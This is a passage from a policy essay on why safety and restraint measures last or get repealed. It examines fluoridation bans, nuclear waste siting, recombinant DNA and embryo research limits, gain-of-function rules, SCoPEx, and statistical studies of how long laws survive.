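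Utah passed the first statewide ban on water fluoridation in March 2025. Until then its communities had decided by local vote, and about half the state's population had fluoridated water. The bill's sponsor, Stephanie Gricius, did not dispute that fluoride had some benefits, but objected to the government giving it to people without their consent (WUSF, 2025). Before signing the ban, Governor Spencer Cox said "it's not a bill I care that much about" (Fortune, 2025). Florida followed in May, after a House vote of 88 to 27. Governor Ron DeSantis called fluoridation "forced medication" (WLRN, *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs measure banning fluoride in Florida tap water*, 2025).

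Distrust of government matters more with fluoridation than it did with the interlock, and some of it now comes from inside government. Kennedy has criticized fluoridation, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. An appeals court threw out that ruling on procedural grounds in May 2026, according to *486. Fluoride update* (Yoho, 2026), a blog post hostile to fluoridation.

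Fluoride also has organised defenders, and they have won more often than they have lost. HealthDay's *Study Warns Fluoride Bans May Raise Tooth Decay in Children* (2026) reports that legislators in at least 21 states had introduced bans by March 2026. In November, Utah and Florida were still the only two states usually listed as having one. *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* (Terrell, 2026), published in a magazine that opposes fluoridation, blames well-organised dental and public health groups for weakening or killing the bills.

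Kentucky's House voted 67–29 in February 2026 to let local water systems decide whether to add fluoride, a year after a similar bill died in the state Senate. Health groups and the Louisville Water Company lobbied against it, according to WKMS's *Kentucky bill to make water fluoridation optional yet again flows out* (2026). Connecticut instead wrote a fluoride level of 0.7 milligrams per liter into state law so that a change in federal advice would not alter it, according to ADA News' *Connecticut bill defends community water fluoridation*.

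### Nuclear waste in Nevada and Finland

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most experts favour burying it deep underground, where rock and engineered barriers would keep it away from people and water long after anyone stopped guarding it. The United States and Finland both set out to do this in the 1980s.

In 1982 the US Congress planned to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository. By 1986 the Department of Energy had narrowed the list to three, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plant and few members of Congress. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". They also had reason to distrust federal assurances about radiation, because the government had carried out more than 900 nuclear tests in the state.

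The design placed metal containers in tunnels in dry volcanic rock, about 300 metres below the surface and about 300 metres above the water table. Nevada's governor used the state's right to object in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate.

Nevada kept fighting the project in court and in Washington. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama, who had promised Nevadans he would stop the project, became president in 2009. His administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped funding the work from the 2011 budget year. By then the government had spent about $15 billion. It has since paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste by 1998, as its contracts required. The 1987 choice of Yucca Mountain is another example of a policy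 that remained law but had no effect.

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act, also from 1987, gave every municipality a veto over nuclear facilities on its territory that the national parliament could not override. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear power firms, investigated four areas for a waste site and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The municipal council had opposed such a site until the mid-1990s, but in January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 in favour. Parliament approved the decision in 2001 by 159 to 3. Posiva began digging in 2004, received a construction licence in 2015 and started a trial run without real waste in 2024. At the site, called Onkalo, copper canisters of waste will be packed in clay more than 400 metres down in the bedrock.

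The veto probably helped by making consent meaningful and giving Posiva a reason to bargain. But Finland also had an easier task. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, so its residents knew the industry and its council depended on the tax revenue. Posiva could also choose a place where people were already friendly. Elsewhere, a right to refuse can lead to a refusal. In 2013, two district councils in Cumbria wanted to continue the British government's search for a site, but the county council ended it.

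A nuclear waste site can open in the United States despite Americans' distrust of the federal government. Leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, sought a repository for waste from nuclear weapons production, and it opened in 1999 after years of dispute with the state. Even at Yucca Mountain, officials in Nye County, the host county, supported continuing the licence review. The result may have depended on whether the county or the state had the right to speak for the hosts.

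The technical objections also had some merit. Critics doubted that Yucca Mountain would stay dry enough, and regulators had to judge its safety over a million years. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 2014 that the design would meet the safety requirements for the period after closure. But Congress had chosen the site before the studies were complete, so Nevadans could reasonably suspect that the conclusion had been decided in advance.

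### How far invisible benefits explain the failures

Rough arithmetic shows why a driver might resent an interlock that saved lives. Suppose that one driver in 5,000 dies in a crash each year, and that a belt prevents 45% of those deaths, the Transportation Research Board's figure for cars. Belts would then save one life a year for about every 11,000 drivers. If each driver starts the car three times a day, that is about 12 million starts for each life saved. The driver notices the interlock at every start, but has almost no chance in any given year of being saved by the belt.

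People who do experience the benefit seem to value it. In a survey of Arizona motorcyclists that Lynn describes, every rider who had been wearing a helmet and hit something believed the helmet had prevented serious injury. The survey could include only survivors, who are always few compared with the people who ride home safely. Fluoride's benefit is even harder to see, because no one can identify a cavity that didn't form.

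The rest of the explanation does less well. The table compares it with three rivals: poor design, distrust of government and organised opponents.

| Measure | Who felt the cost | Poor design | Distrust of government | Organised opponents | Organised defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Nearly all drivers of new cars | Major factor | Some | Few; mostly individual letters | Almost none |
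| Helmet laws | Motorcyclists | Minor | Some | Major factor | Weak: mainly officials and doctors |
| Fluoridation | Few people notice it | Minor, though safety is disputed | Major factor | Strong in some places | Strong: dentists and health groups |
| Yucca Mountain | One state | Disputed | Major factor | Major factor: the state itself | Strong: power companies and states storing waste |

Only the interlock inconvenienced a large share of the public every day and had almost no one to defend it. Even NHTSA saw it as temporary and wanted air bags instead. Helmet laws and Yucca Mountain burdened a minority, which made it easier for the people affected to organise. Fluoridation places no noticeable burden on most people, so its opponents have had to persuade them that it is dangerous or violates their rights.

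Organised defenders help a safety measure survive, but they do not guarantee it. Dentists have kept most states from banning fluoride. Power companies have far more money than dentists, but could not get Yucca Mountain opened against a determined state government. Most of the public supported helmet laws, but the laws were still repealed because that support was passive.

Removing a safety measure can make its benefit visible, although that takes time and someone has to collect the data. Calgary, in Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. Researchers later found more tooth decay among children there than in Edmonton, which had continued. In 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters chose to bring fluoride back, and the city resumed fluoridation in 2025. Nebraska repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 1977 and restored it in 1989, after which serious head injuries among motorcyclists fell by 22%.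 In 2024 the state weakened the law by exempting riders aged 21 and over who can prove they have completed a training course.

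## Safety rules that scientists made for themselves

Seat belt and helmet laws restricted large numbers of voters. A rule about laboratory work restricts far fewer people, so scientists can often agree on one among themselves. A small profession can agree more easily than a country because its members read the same journals and depend on the same few funders. A funder can also enforce the rule by withholding grants. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, treats lasting agreement on norms as one of three main themes in governing new technologies.

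Self-regulation also has weaknesses. A funder's rules bind only the people it funds, and the scientists who set the limits usually want the research to continue. The public may hear of a risk only after experts have decided how to handle it, or never. AI companies' voluntary commitments have similar weaknesses, and there is no funder to enforce them.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They often copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that a harmless strain might pick up genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer and then escape the lab. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most researchers complied. David Baltimore of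 MIT, a member of the group, later said of these experiments, "we didn't want to see them done at all".

About 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They proposed keeping the most dangerous experiments on hold and letting the rest resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. The safeguards were both physical, such as sealed cabinets, and biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these proposals into guidelines. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company without federal money could legally ignore them.

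On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. He said that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". The city set up a review board of residents and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met twice a week that autumn, questioned scientists and staged debates between supporters of rival safety plans. The board let the research go ahead but added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which the federal guidelines did not require. The city council made these rules law in February 1977. Towns including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley held similar discussions.

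Some members of Congress wanted a national law that would cover companies too. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission independent of NIH. Scientists lobbied hard against such bills, and new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. None of the bills passed. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

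Many scientists regard Asilomar as a model of self-restraint. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, gave up work they wanted to do, and loosened the rules as evidence came in. The guidelines have also lasted, and NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the new policy as covering all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk research. NIH's comparison of the old and proposed rules (2026) shows that the new ones would still apply only to institutions with NIH support, so a gap that worried Congress in 1977 would remain.

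Critics such as Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how societies govern science, fault the meeting's organisers for limiting the agenda to laboratory safety and setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Participants therefore discussed how to do the research safely, but not what people should use it for or who should decide. Those questions came back later, and Congress now blocks clinical trials of gene-edited embryos through an appropriations rider.

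Issues in Science and Technology gives the Cambridge hearings much of the credit for public trust, and notes that the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted that industry anyway, but its growth in Cambridge is still evidence that a local safety law need not drive research away.

### Britain's 14-day limit

Britain dealt with the question of purpose first. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its members included lawyers, social workers and a theologian as well as doctors and scientists. In 1984 they proposed that researchers should be allowed to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for at most 14 days. Around that time, a band of cells called the primitive streak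 appears, after which the embryo can rarely split into twins. The embryo has no nervous system at this stage.

Warnock explained that a law on embryo research needed a clear line and that "everyone can count up to 14". She did not claim to have found the moment when an embryo gains moral status. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) calls the number arbitrary, although Warnock denied having chosen it at random.

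In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients then spent five years arguing publicly for the research, while a voluntary body licensed it. In 1990 members of Parliament voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to break the 14-day limit, even in privately funded research, and created a regulator, the HFEA.

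The long debate gave opponents several years to make their case, and they came close to winning, so they could not complain that scientists had settled the matter in private. The compromise also gave researchers legal permission, and it gave people who objected to the research a limit that researchers could not relax by themselves.

The limit has survived for 36 years, but for most of that time it restricted almost no research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* dates the necessary techniques to 2016. Scientists now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. Only the last decade has tested whether the rule can survive when it stops work that scientists want to do.

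Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research is growing. In 2024, the HFEA's chief executive announced that the regulator recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the Bishop of Chelmsford accepted that such research might bring medical benefits but opposed going past 14 days, arguing that individuality matters to an embryo's moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026).

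Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, opened that debate by suggesting that ministers might get the power to extend the limit through a statutory instrument, which needs no new act. That would make the rule easier to update but also easier to weaken. Deech also mentioned the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" if Parliament reopened the law, according to Hansard (2026). A restraint can last partly because people who want to loosen it fear getting a stricter one, which may help explain why Parliament has updated the act by a new statute only once, in 2008.

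The evidence on public opinion is thinner than some headlines suggest. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports a study in which people largely backed extending the limit. But a 2023 public dialogue recommended talking to more people, from more communities, before drawing conclusions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics and its partners have since held conversations with 135 people, many from groups that medical research tends to overlook, and then recruited more than 100 others, broadly reflecting the UK population, for a Citizens' Summit. According to the Council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), participants were to spend 25 hours over six sessions learning about embryos, hearing from people who disagreed, and discussing fictional scenes set under different rules. Because the participants were briefed,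 their conclusions may differ from what other voters think.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. In early December the limit on human embryo research was still 14 days, and the council's *Public dialogue* presented the limit's future as an open question.

Scientists can now grow models of embryos from stem cells, which the British act does not cover. Researchers follow a voluntary code from 2024, which the Nuffield Council supports as a first step. The Council warns that a code alone may not prevent a public backlash if, for instance, a model developed the capacity to feel pain. It also opposes simply treating the models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation in Australia has effectively halted the research there.

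### Making pathogens more dangerous

The United States never had a comparable public debate about its rules on risky pathogen research before a crisis. In 2011 scientists announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. It might reveal which natural mutations to watch for, but it might also cause a pandemic if the altered virus escaped. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers voluntarily stopped these experiments for about a year while the US government drew up rules. Those rules have changed repeatedly since.

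| Date | What the US government did | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Required extra review of certain experiments on a short list of pathogens | Obama |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Obama |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and began reviewing risky proposals case by case | Trump |
| May 2024 | Announced reviews for a wider range of studies, to begin a year later | Biden |
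| May 2025 | Suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a new policy | Trump |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of outcome | Trump |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. Few people outside science paid attention to what happened next. In 2018 officials approved two bird flu projects under the new review system without announcing it publicly, and most people who cared about the subject learned of the approvals from the press the following year.

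COVID-19 made risky virus research a national political dispute. The United States had funded research in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, and politicians, particularly Republicans, attacked health officials over that funding. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. *US Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) reports that the debate over lab safety grew sharper as politicians questioned the virus's origin. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says the pandemic and the Wuhan research prompted President Biden's policy.

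Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of lax oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity. Zimmer and Mueller report that he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it.

Trump's order allowed 120 days for a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, saw no practical reason for missing that deadline (Reason, 2025). The White House finished the policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as progress on a pledge that the agency's director had made to the American public.

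The seven banned outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research counts as dangerous only if it could also seriously harm society. Projects that might meet this definition need approval from a new independent body, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the work.

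That approach covers more but is harder to apply. Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

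The suspension will continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, and the deadlines for this work run into January 2027. Even then, the ban will cover only federal money, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledges that stopping all such research would therefore take a new law. The ban also does not cover most purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens on a computer.

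Public attention has therefore produced stricter rules but not more durable ones. The 2026 ban is still executive policy, so the next president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's policy. A Democratic president might see it as a product of Republican anger over COVID-19. But Biden also tightened the rules, so some form of oversight has support in both parties. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, made a reasonable case to senators that policy rarely moves as fast as science and that oversight needs to be flexible (Wolinetz, 2024). But that flexibility also makes it easier for officials to drop rules for political reasons.

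### A balloon over Sweden

Researchers at Harvard set up unusually careful supervision for an experiment called SCoPEx, but the experiment still failed to win acceptance. They wanted to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A balloon would eventually release up to about two kilograms of material, mostly chalk dust, and measure how it behaved. That amount was far too small to affect the climate. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any material.

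Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019 to review the project's safety, legality and public engagement. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled. They complained that the researchers had arranged it without consulting anyone in Sweden. They also thought that solar geoengineering was too dangerous to develop and would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and in March the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in 2024 that the project had ended.

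The researchers could show that the balloon was safe, but this did not answer critics who opposed the whole technology. But those critics were a few organisations, and nobody had asked Swedes in general what they wanted. Stopping SCoPEx also did not restrain people with less supervision. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban in response.

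### When expert rules need a public

The NIH guidelines are good evidence for the insider position because they have lasted half a century without a federal law or a popular movement behind them. But the circumstances were favourable. Researchers accepted the rules, NIH kept paying for research, and the feared accident never happened, so few outsiders had a reason to interfere.

Rules written by experts became harder to maintain when outsiders asked whether the work should happen at all. The helmet laws had a similar problem with riders who objected to being forced to wear helmets. A committee of specialists has no special authority to settle disagreements about the purpose of research, and politicians or organised opponents can overrule it.

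Involving the public early seems to work better than letting it discover the issue during a crisis. Britain debated embryo research before any laboratory was near the limit, whereas most Americans first heard of gain-of-function research while millions of people were dying and the parties were looking for someone to blame. But we can't tell from the British case how much the debate itself contributed, because Parliament also wrote the result into law. Such debate is also slow. Britain took six years to get from Warnock's report to a law, and could wait that long because scientists were at least three decades away from coming near the limit.

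## What predicts whether a law is repealed

Britain's embryo limit has lasted 36 years, while the American interlock rule lasted about one year. People remember cases like these partly because they are extreme. To find out what usually happens, political scientists and economists have followed hundreds or thousands of policies for years after they took effect. Most of the policies stayed in force after the arguments over them ended, but a change of party in power or continued public attention put some at risk.

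### How a policy makes friends and enemies

Policy feedback occurs when a policy already in force creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives. After the American Civil War, for example, the government paid pensions to Union army veterans. As the pensions expanded, they helped the Grand Army of the Republic, a veterans' organisation, to attract more members. The organisation set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions.

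Feedback can also turn people against a policy. The IBM Center for The Business of Government gives the example of a 1988 law that expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Enrollees protested at having to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, and Congress repealed the law the next year.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the network of groups and officials that ran the old system. It also helps when reforms lead firms and consumers to make investments that would lose value if the old rules came back. Airline deregulation did both. Until 1978 a federal agency decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended those controls and later abolished the agency. New airlines entered the market, some old ones went bankrupt, and the survivors rebuilt their networks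 around hub airports. A politician who wanted to restore the old system would have found few airlines still suited to it.

Reforms to US government purchasing in the 1990s had weaker effects. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's view that the reforms won over many career officials, abolished a forum where losing bidders could challenge technology contracts, and gained supporters among companies that had not traditionally sold to the government. But the old interest groups remained, including the lawyers who handled bid protests, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a scandal than from encouraging officials to take risks. Kelman, who led the reforms, agreed with this analysis, which makes it more credible.

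Patashnik's evidence comes from case studies, however, where cause and effect are hard to separate. Firms invest in a new system partly because they expect it to last, so a long-lived reform will have attracted plenty of investment even if something else kept it in place.

### Warning signs

Patashnik and Weaver complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020) that policy analysts ask whether a proposal is cost-effective, fair and able to pass, but rarely whether it will gain supporters once enacted. They offer a checklist of warning signs that a policy may not last and apply it to the 2010 Affordable Care Act.

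Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that one important warning sign is a policy that spreads its benefits thinly over many people but imposes large, immediate losses on a particular group. Timing also matters. The health law caused some people to lose their existing insurance plans early on, while several of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Patashnik also mentioned policies that only one party supports, that rely on unwilling state governments, or that disappoint the activists who would otherwise defend them.

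Many restraint policies show several of these signs. Patashnik notes that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if their total effect is large. Motorcycle helmet laws had the same problem.

When a policy has an end date, its opponents only have to prevent a vote to renew it. In 2021 Patashnik suggested that if Democrats had to make some new benefits temporary, they should choose those with well-organised recipients, such as dental care for older people, because a later Congress would feel pressure to renew them. He suggested that the other programmes should run for at least a decade. But many of the tax credits and health benefits that Congress expanded during the pandemic expired even though millions of people had received them.

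### Hazard rates and survival

Researchers study how long policies last using survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, where it is used to measure how long patients live after a diagnosis or treatment. The hazard rate is the chance that a policy still in force is repealed in the next period, usually a year or a two-year Congress. Survival is the share of policies still in force after a given time.

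If the yearly hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

survival = (1 − h)^t

A law with a 2% risk of repeal each year has about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years (0.98^20). If the yearly risk is 4%, the chance falls to about 44%.

| Yearly risk of repeal | Survives 4 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
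| 4% | 85% | 66% | 44% | 20% |

Surviving one presidential term under a hostile government is therefore weak evidence that a law is secure, because even a law with a 4% yearly risk of repeal will usually last four years.

Real hazard rates change over time. A law that faces a 3% yearly risk of repeal for its first ten years and 1% for the next ten has about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, the same as a law with a steady 2% risk. But if it survives the first decade, it has a 90% chance of surviving the second, compared with 82% for the law with the steady risk.

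The average risk of repeal can also fall without any law becoming safer. If half the laws in a group have a 5% yearly risk and half have a 1% risk, the average starts at 3%. Because the vulnerable laws are repealed faster, the average among the survivors falls to about 2.2% after 20 years. A hazard rate that falls with age therefore doesn't by itself show that laws become harder to repeal as they get older.

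### What happened to 2,059 federal programmes

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced what happened to US federal programmes after Congress created them, to test the old saying that government programmes never die. It recorded when each programme ended, when Congress restructured it, and how its funding changed. The data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

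In Patashnik's summary of the results for the Niskanen Center, a programme in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance each year of being changed or ended, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. At those annual rates, more than a third of programmes would be changed or ended in their first decade, but only about a tenth would be ended. About 15% of programmes ended within 20 years. Counting only terminations would therefore miss most of the cases in which a programme was changed or ended in its first decade.

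Berry and colleagues argue that a Congress is most likely to end, change or cut programmes when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. Consistent with this, programmes changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties, and terminations rose sharply in President Reagan's first year.

That is some of the best evidence that a change of government matters in itself. It doesn't show that voters wanted the programmes gone. Elections are usually decided by the economy or an unpopular president, so a programme can lose its protectors in an election in which hardly anyone mentioned it.

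### When Congress repeals major laws

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa used a legal database to find when Congress repealed any provisions of landmark US laws from 1951 to 2006. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he reports that the risk of such a repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, after a law passed and then fell steadily.

The risk of repeal probably rises at first because most of the politicians who passed a new law are still in office, and its opponents need time to win elections. By the time opponents have the votes, they may also have many laws they want to undo. The rise would otherwise be puzzling, since a new law has had little time to gain supporters. The gradual loss of weak laws cannot explain it, because that would make the average risk fall from the start.

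Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one provision. By that definition, Ragusa estimated in 2010 that the new health law had a 52% chance of repeal during the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and a 69% chance during the following Congress if they won the House, the Senate and the presidency by 2012. These figures were high largely because the law had perhaps 1,300 provisions. One candidate for repeal was a business tax-reporting rule, which some Democrats also wanted to drop.

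In the model, divided government also reduced the estimated risk of repeal by 25%, and the estimated risk fell by 20% if the party that passed the law still controlled at least one chamber. These are relative reductions, so a 4% risk would fall to 3% under divided government. Laws that passed under divided government lasted longer, but that difference appeared only when Ragusa followed them for long enough.

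In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and histories for every major repeal by Congress from 1877 to 2012. They found 89, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were more common when the majority party was united on policy and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority.

Party unity and a long time out of power each strengthened the other's effect on repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, give the example of the Republicans in 1995, who had just taken control of both chambers after decades mostly in the minority. For a party in that position, an increase of one standard deviation in unity raised the predicted probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater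 unity made no difference. Repeals are rare, with 89 in 135 years, so even a tripled probability may be small.

Tax laws were especially vulnerable, as were laws made for a war, which Congress often repealed soon after the war ended. Bipartisan support seemed to protect laws from repeal. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, by Ragusa and Birkhead's estimates, a bill supported by all of the majority party was more likely to face repeal than one supported by half of each party.

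One-party control of Washington only weakly predicts repeal. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives several reasons. Politicians writing a new law can trade votes and adjust its details until they have a majority, but a simple repeal offers only a choice between the law and whatever came before it. People who benefit from the law will fight to keep it. The party that passed it will also defend it, even if it has faults, to deny its rivals a victory.

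Ragusa and Birkhead compared repeals with four other types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. The comparison probably overstates somewhat how hard it is to repeal a law, because politicians also propose repeals to please their supporters. Congress, for example, held more than 50 votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016.

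Forecasts based on this research are far from certain. The Medicare law of 1988 lasted only a year, although the same party controlled Congress throughout, and Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* points out that the case does not fit all of Ragusa's criteria. Before the 2025–26 Congress, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate and health law, had a good chance of surviving. Companies in many Republican districts received its subsidies, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits too soon. Congress still ended many of the credits early in July 2025. The law survived, but the subsidies had not created enough supporters to protect some of its most important parts.

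### More than 800 close referendums

To measure what passing a law changes, a researcher needs to follow similar proposals that failed as well as laws that passed. A law may last a century and still make little difference, because legislators would have passed it a few years later anyway.

To make that comparison, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). A referendum was close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

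The method is called a regression discontinuity design. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, since a rainy day or a late advertisement could have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. If proposals that barely passed are much more likely to be in force decades later than those that barely failed, the vote itself is the most plausible reason.

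Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals became law within a few decades, but few did after that.

Trivial laws that nobody bothered to repeal don't explain the gap. Freitas-Groff scored the policies for importance and looked at official predictions of their cost, and neither made a difference. The results were also similar across policy topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often remove such laws.

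Freitas-Groff argues that ballot results last because attention fades. Supporters and opponents put a question on the ballot when interest is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Few people still want to reopen the question, so the result stands whether or not voters still agree with it. The data showed no sign that people changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support.

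Defeats last for the same reason, so opponents who narrowly block a safety rule may keep it from becoming law for decades. But they can lose that advantage if supporters try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Towns that narrowly rejected a proposal later held an average of about 0.5 more such referendums than towns that narrowly approved one.

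### Why the results differ

Berry and colleagues found that programmes often change or end, while Freitas-Groff found that policies last for generations. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it followed | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Berry and colleagues | Federal programmes created 1971–2003 | Endings, restructurings and changes in funding |
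| Ragusa's study of landmark laws | Major federal laws of 1951–2006 | Repeal of at least one provision |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Congress, 1877–2012 | Major repeals only |
| Freitas-Groff | Close state referendums since 1900 | Whether the policy, or a version of it, was in force |

A programme usually needs money, so Congress has regular opportunities to cut it, whereas most statutes stay in force unless someone acts. Laws look less durable if losing one provision counts as repeal than if any surviving version counts as survival. The health law would count as repealed in Ragusa's data but as still in force by Freitas-Groff's standard.

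Winning the first vote makes less difference for a very popular proposal than for a close one, because the popular proposal would probably pass later if it failed. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years. Congress may also differ from state referendums, since bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, though the sample was small.

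Freitas-Groff's results are harder to explain by policy feedback. A defeated proposal creates no beneficiaries, yet most proposals that narrowly failed were still not law a century later, so the supporters a new policy creates can't be the whole explanation for persistence. Patashnik studied large reforms that reorganised industries or threatened powerful groups, and few state referendums do either. Feedback probably matters most for policies that somebody has a strong reason to attack, and fading interest may be enough to explain why other policies persist.

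### Attention before and after a vote

Public attention may therefore help advocates get a restraint policy adopted but make it less likely to last. Culpepper's work suggests that groups with less money than an industry do best when the public is watching. But Freitas-Groff found that policies were modestly less persistent if they had received more news coverage before the election campaign or directly affected more people. Ragusa's analysis of the health law is consistent with that finding, since Ragusa listed the public's low interest in health care among the obstacles to repeal.

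When a burst of public attention fades, roughly as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts, a law is protected only from people who would have to win a public fight to remove it. Opponents can still weaken it through the courts or the agency that applies it, which is easier when few people are watching. Patashnik cites research on environmental laws which found that opponents often did this after losing the original vote. Freitas-Groff's data would miss much of this weakening, because a weakened version could still count as the policy.

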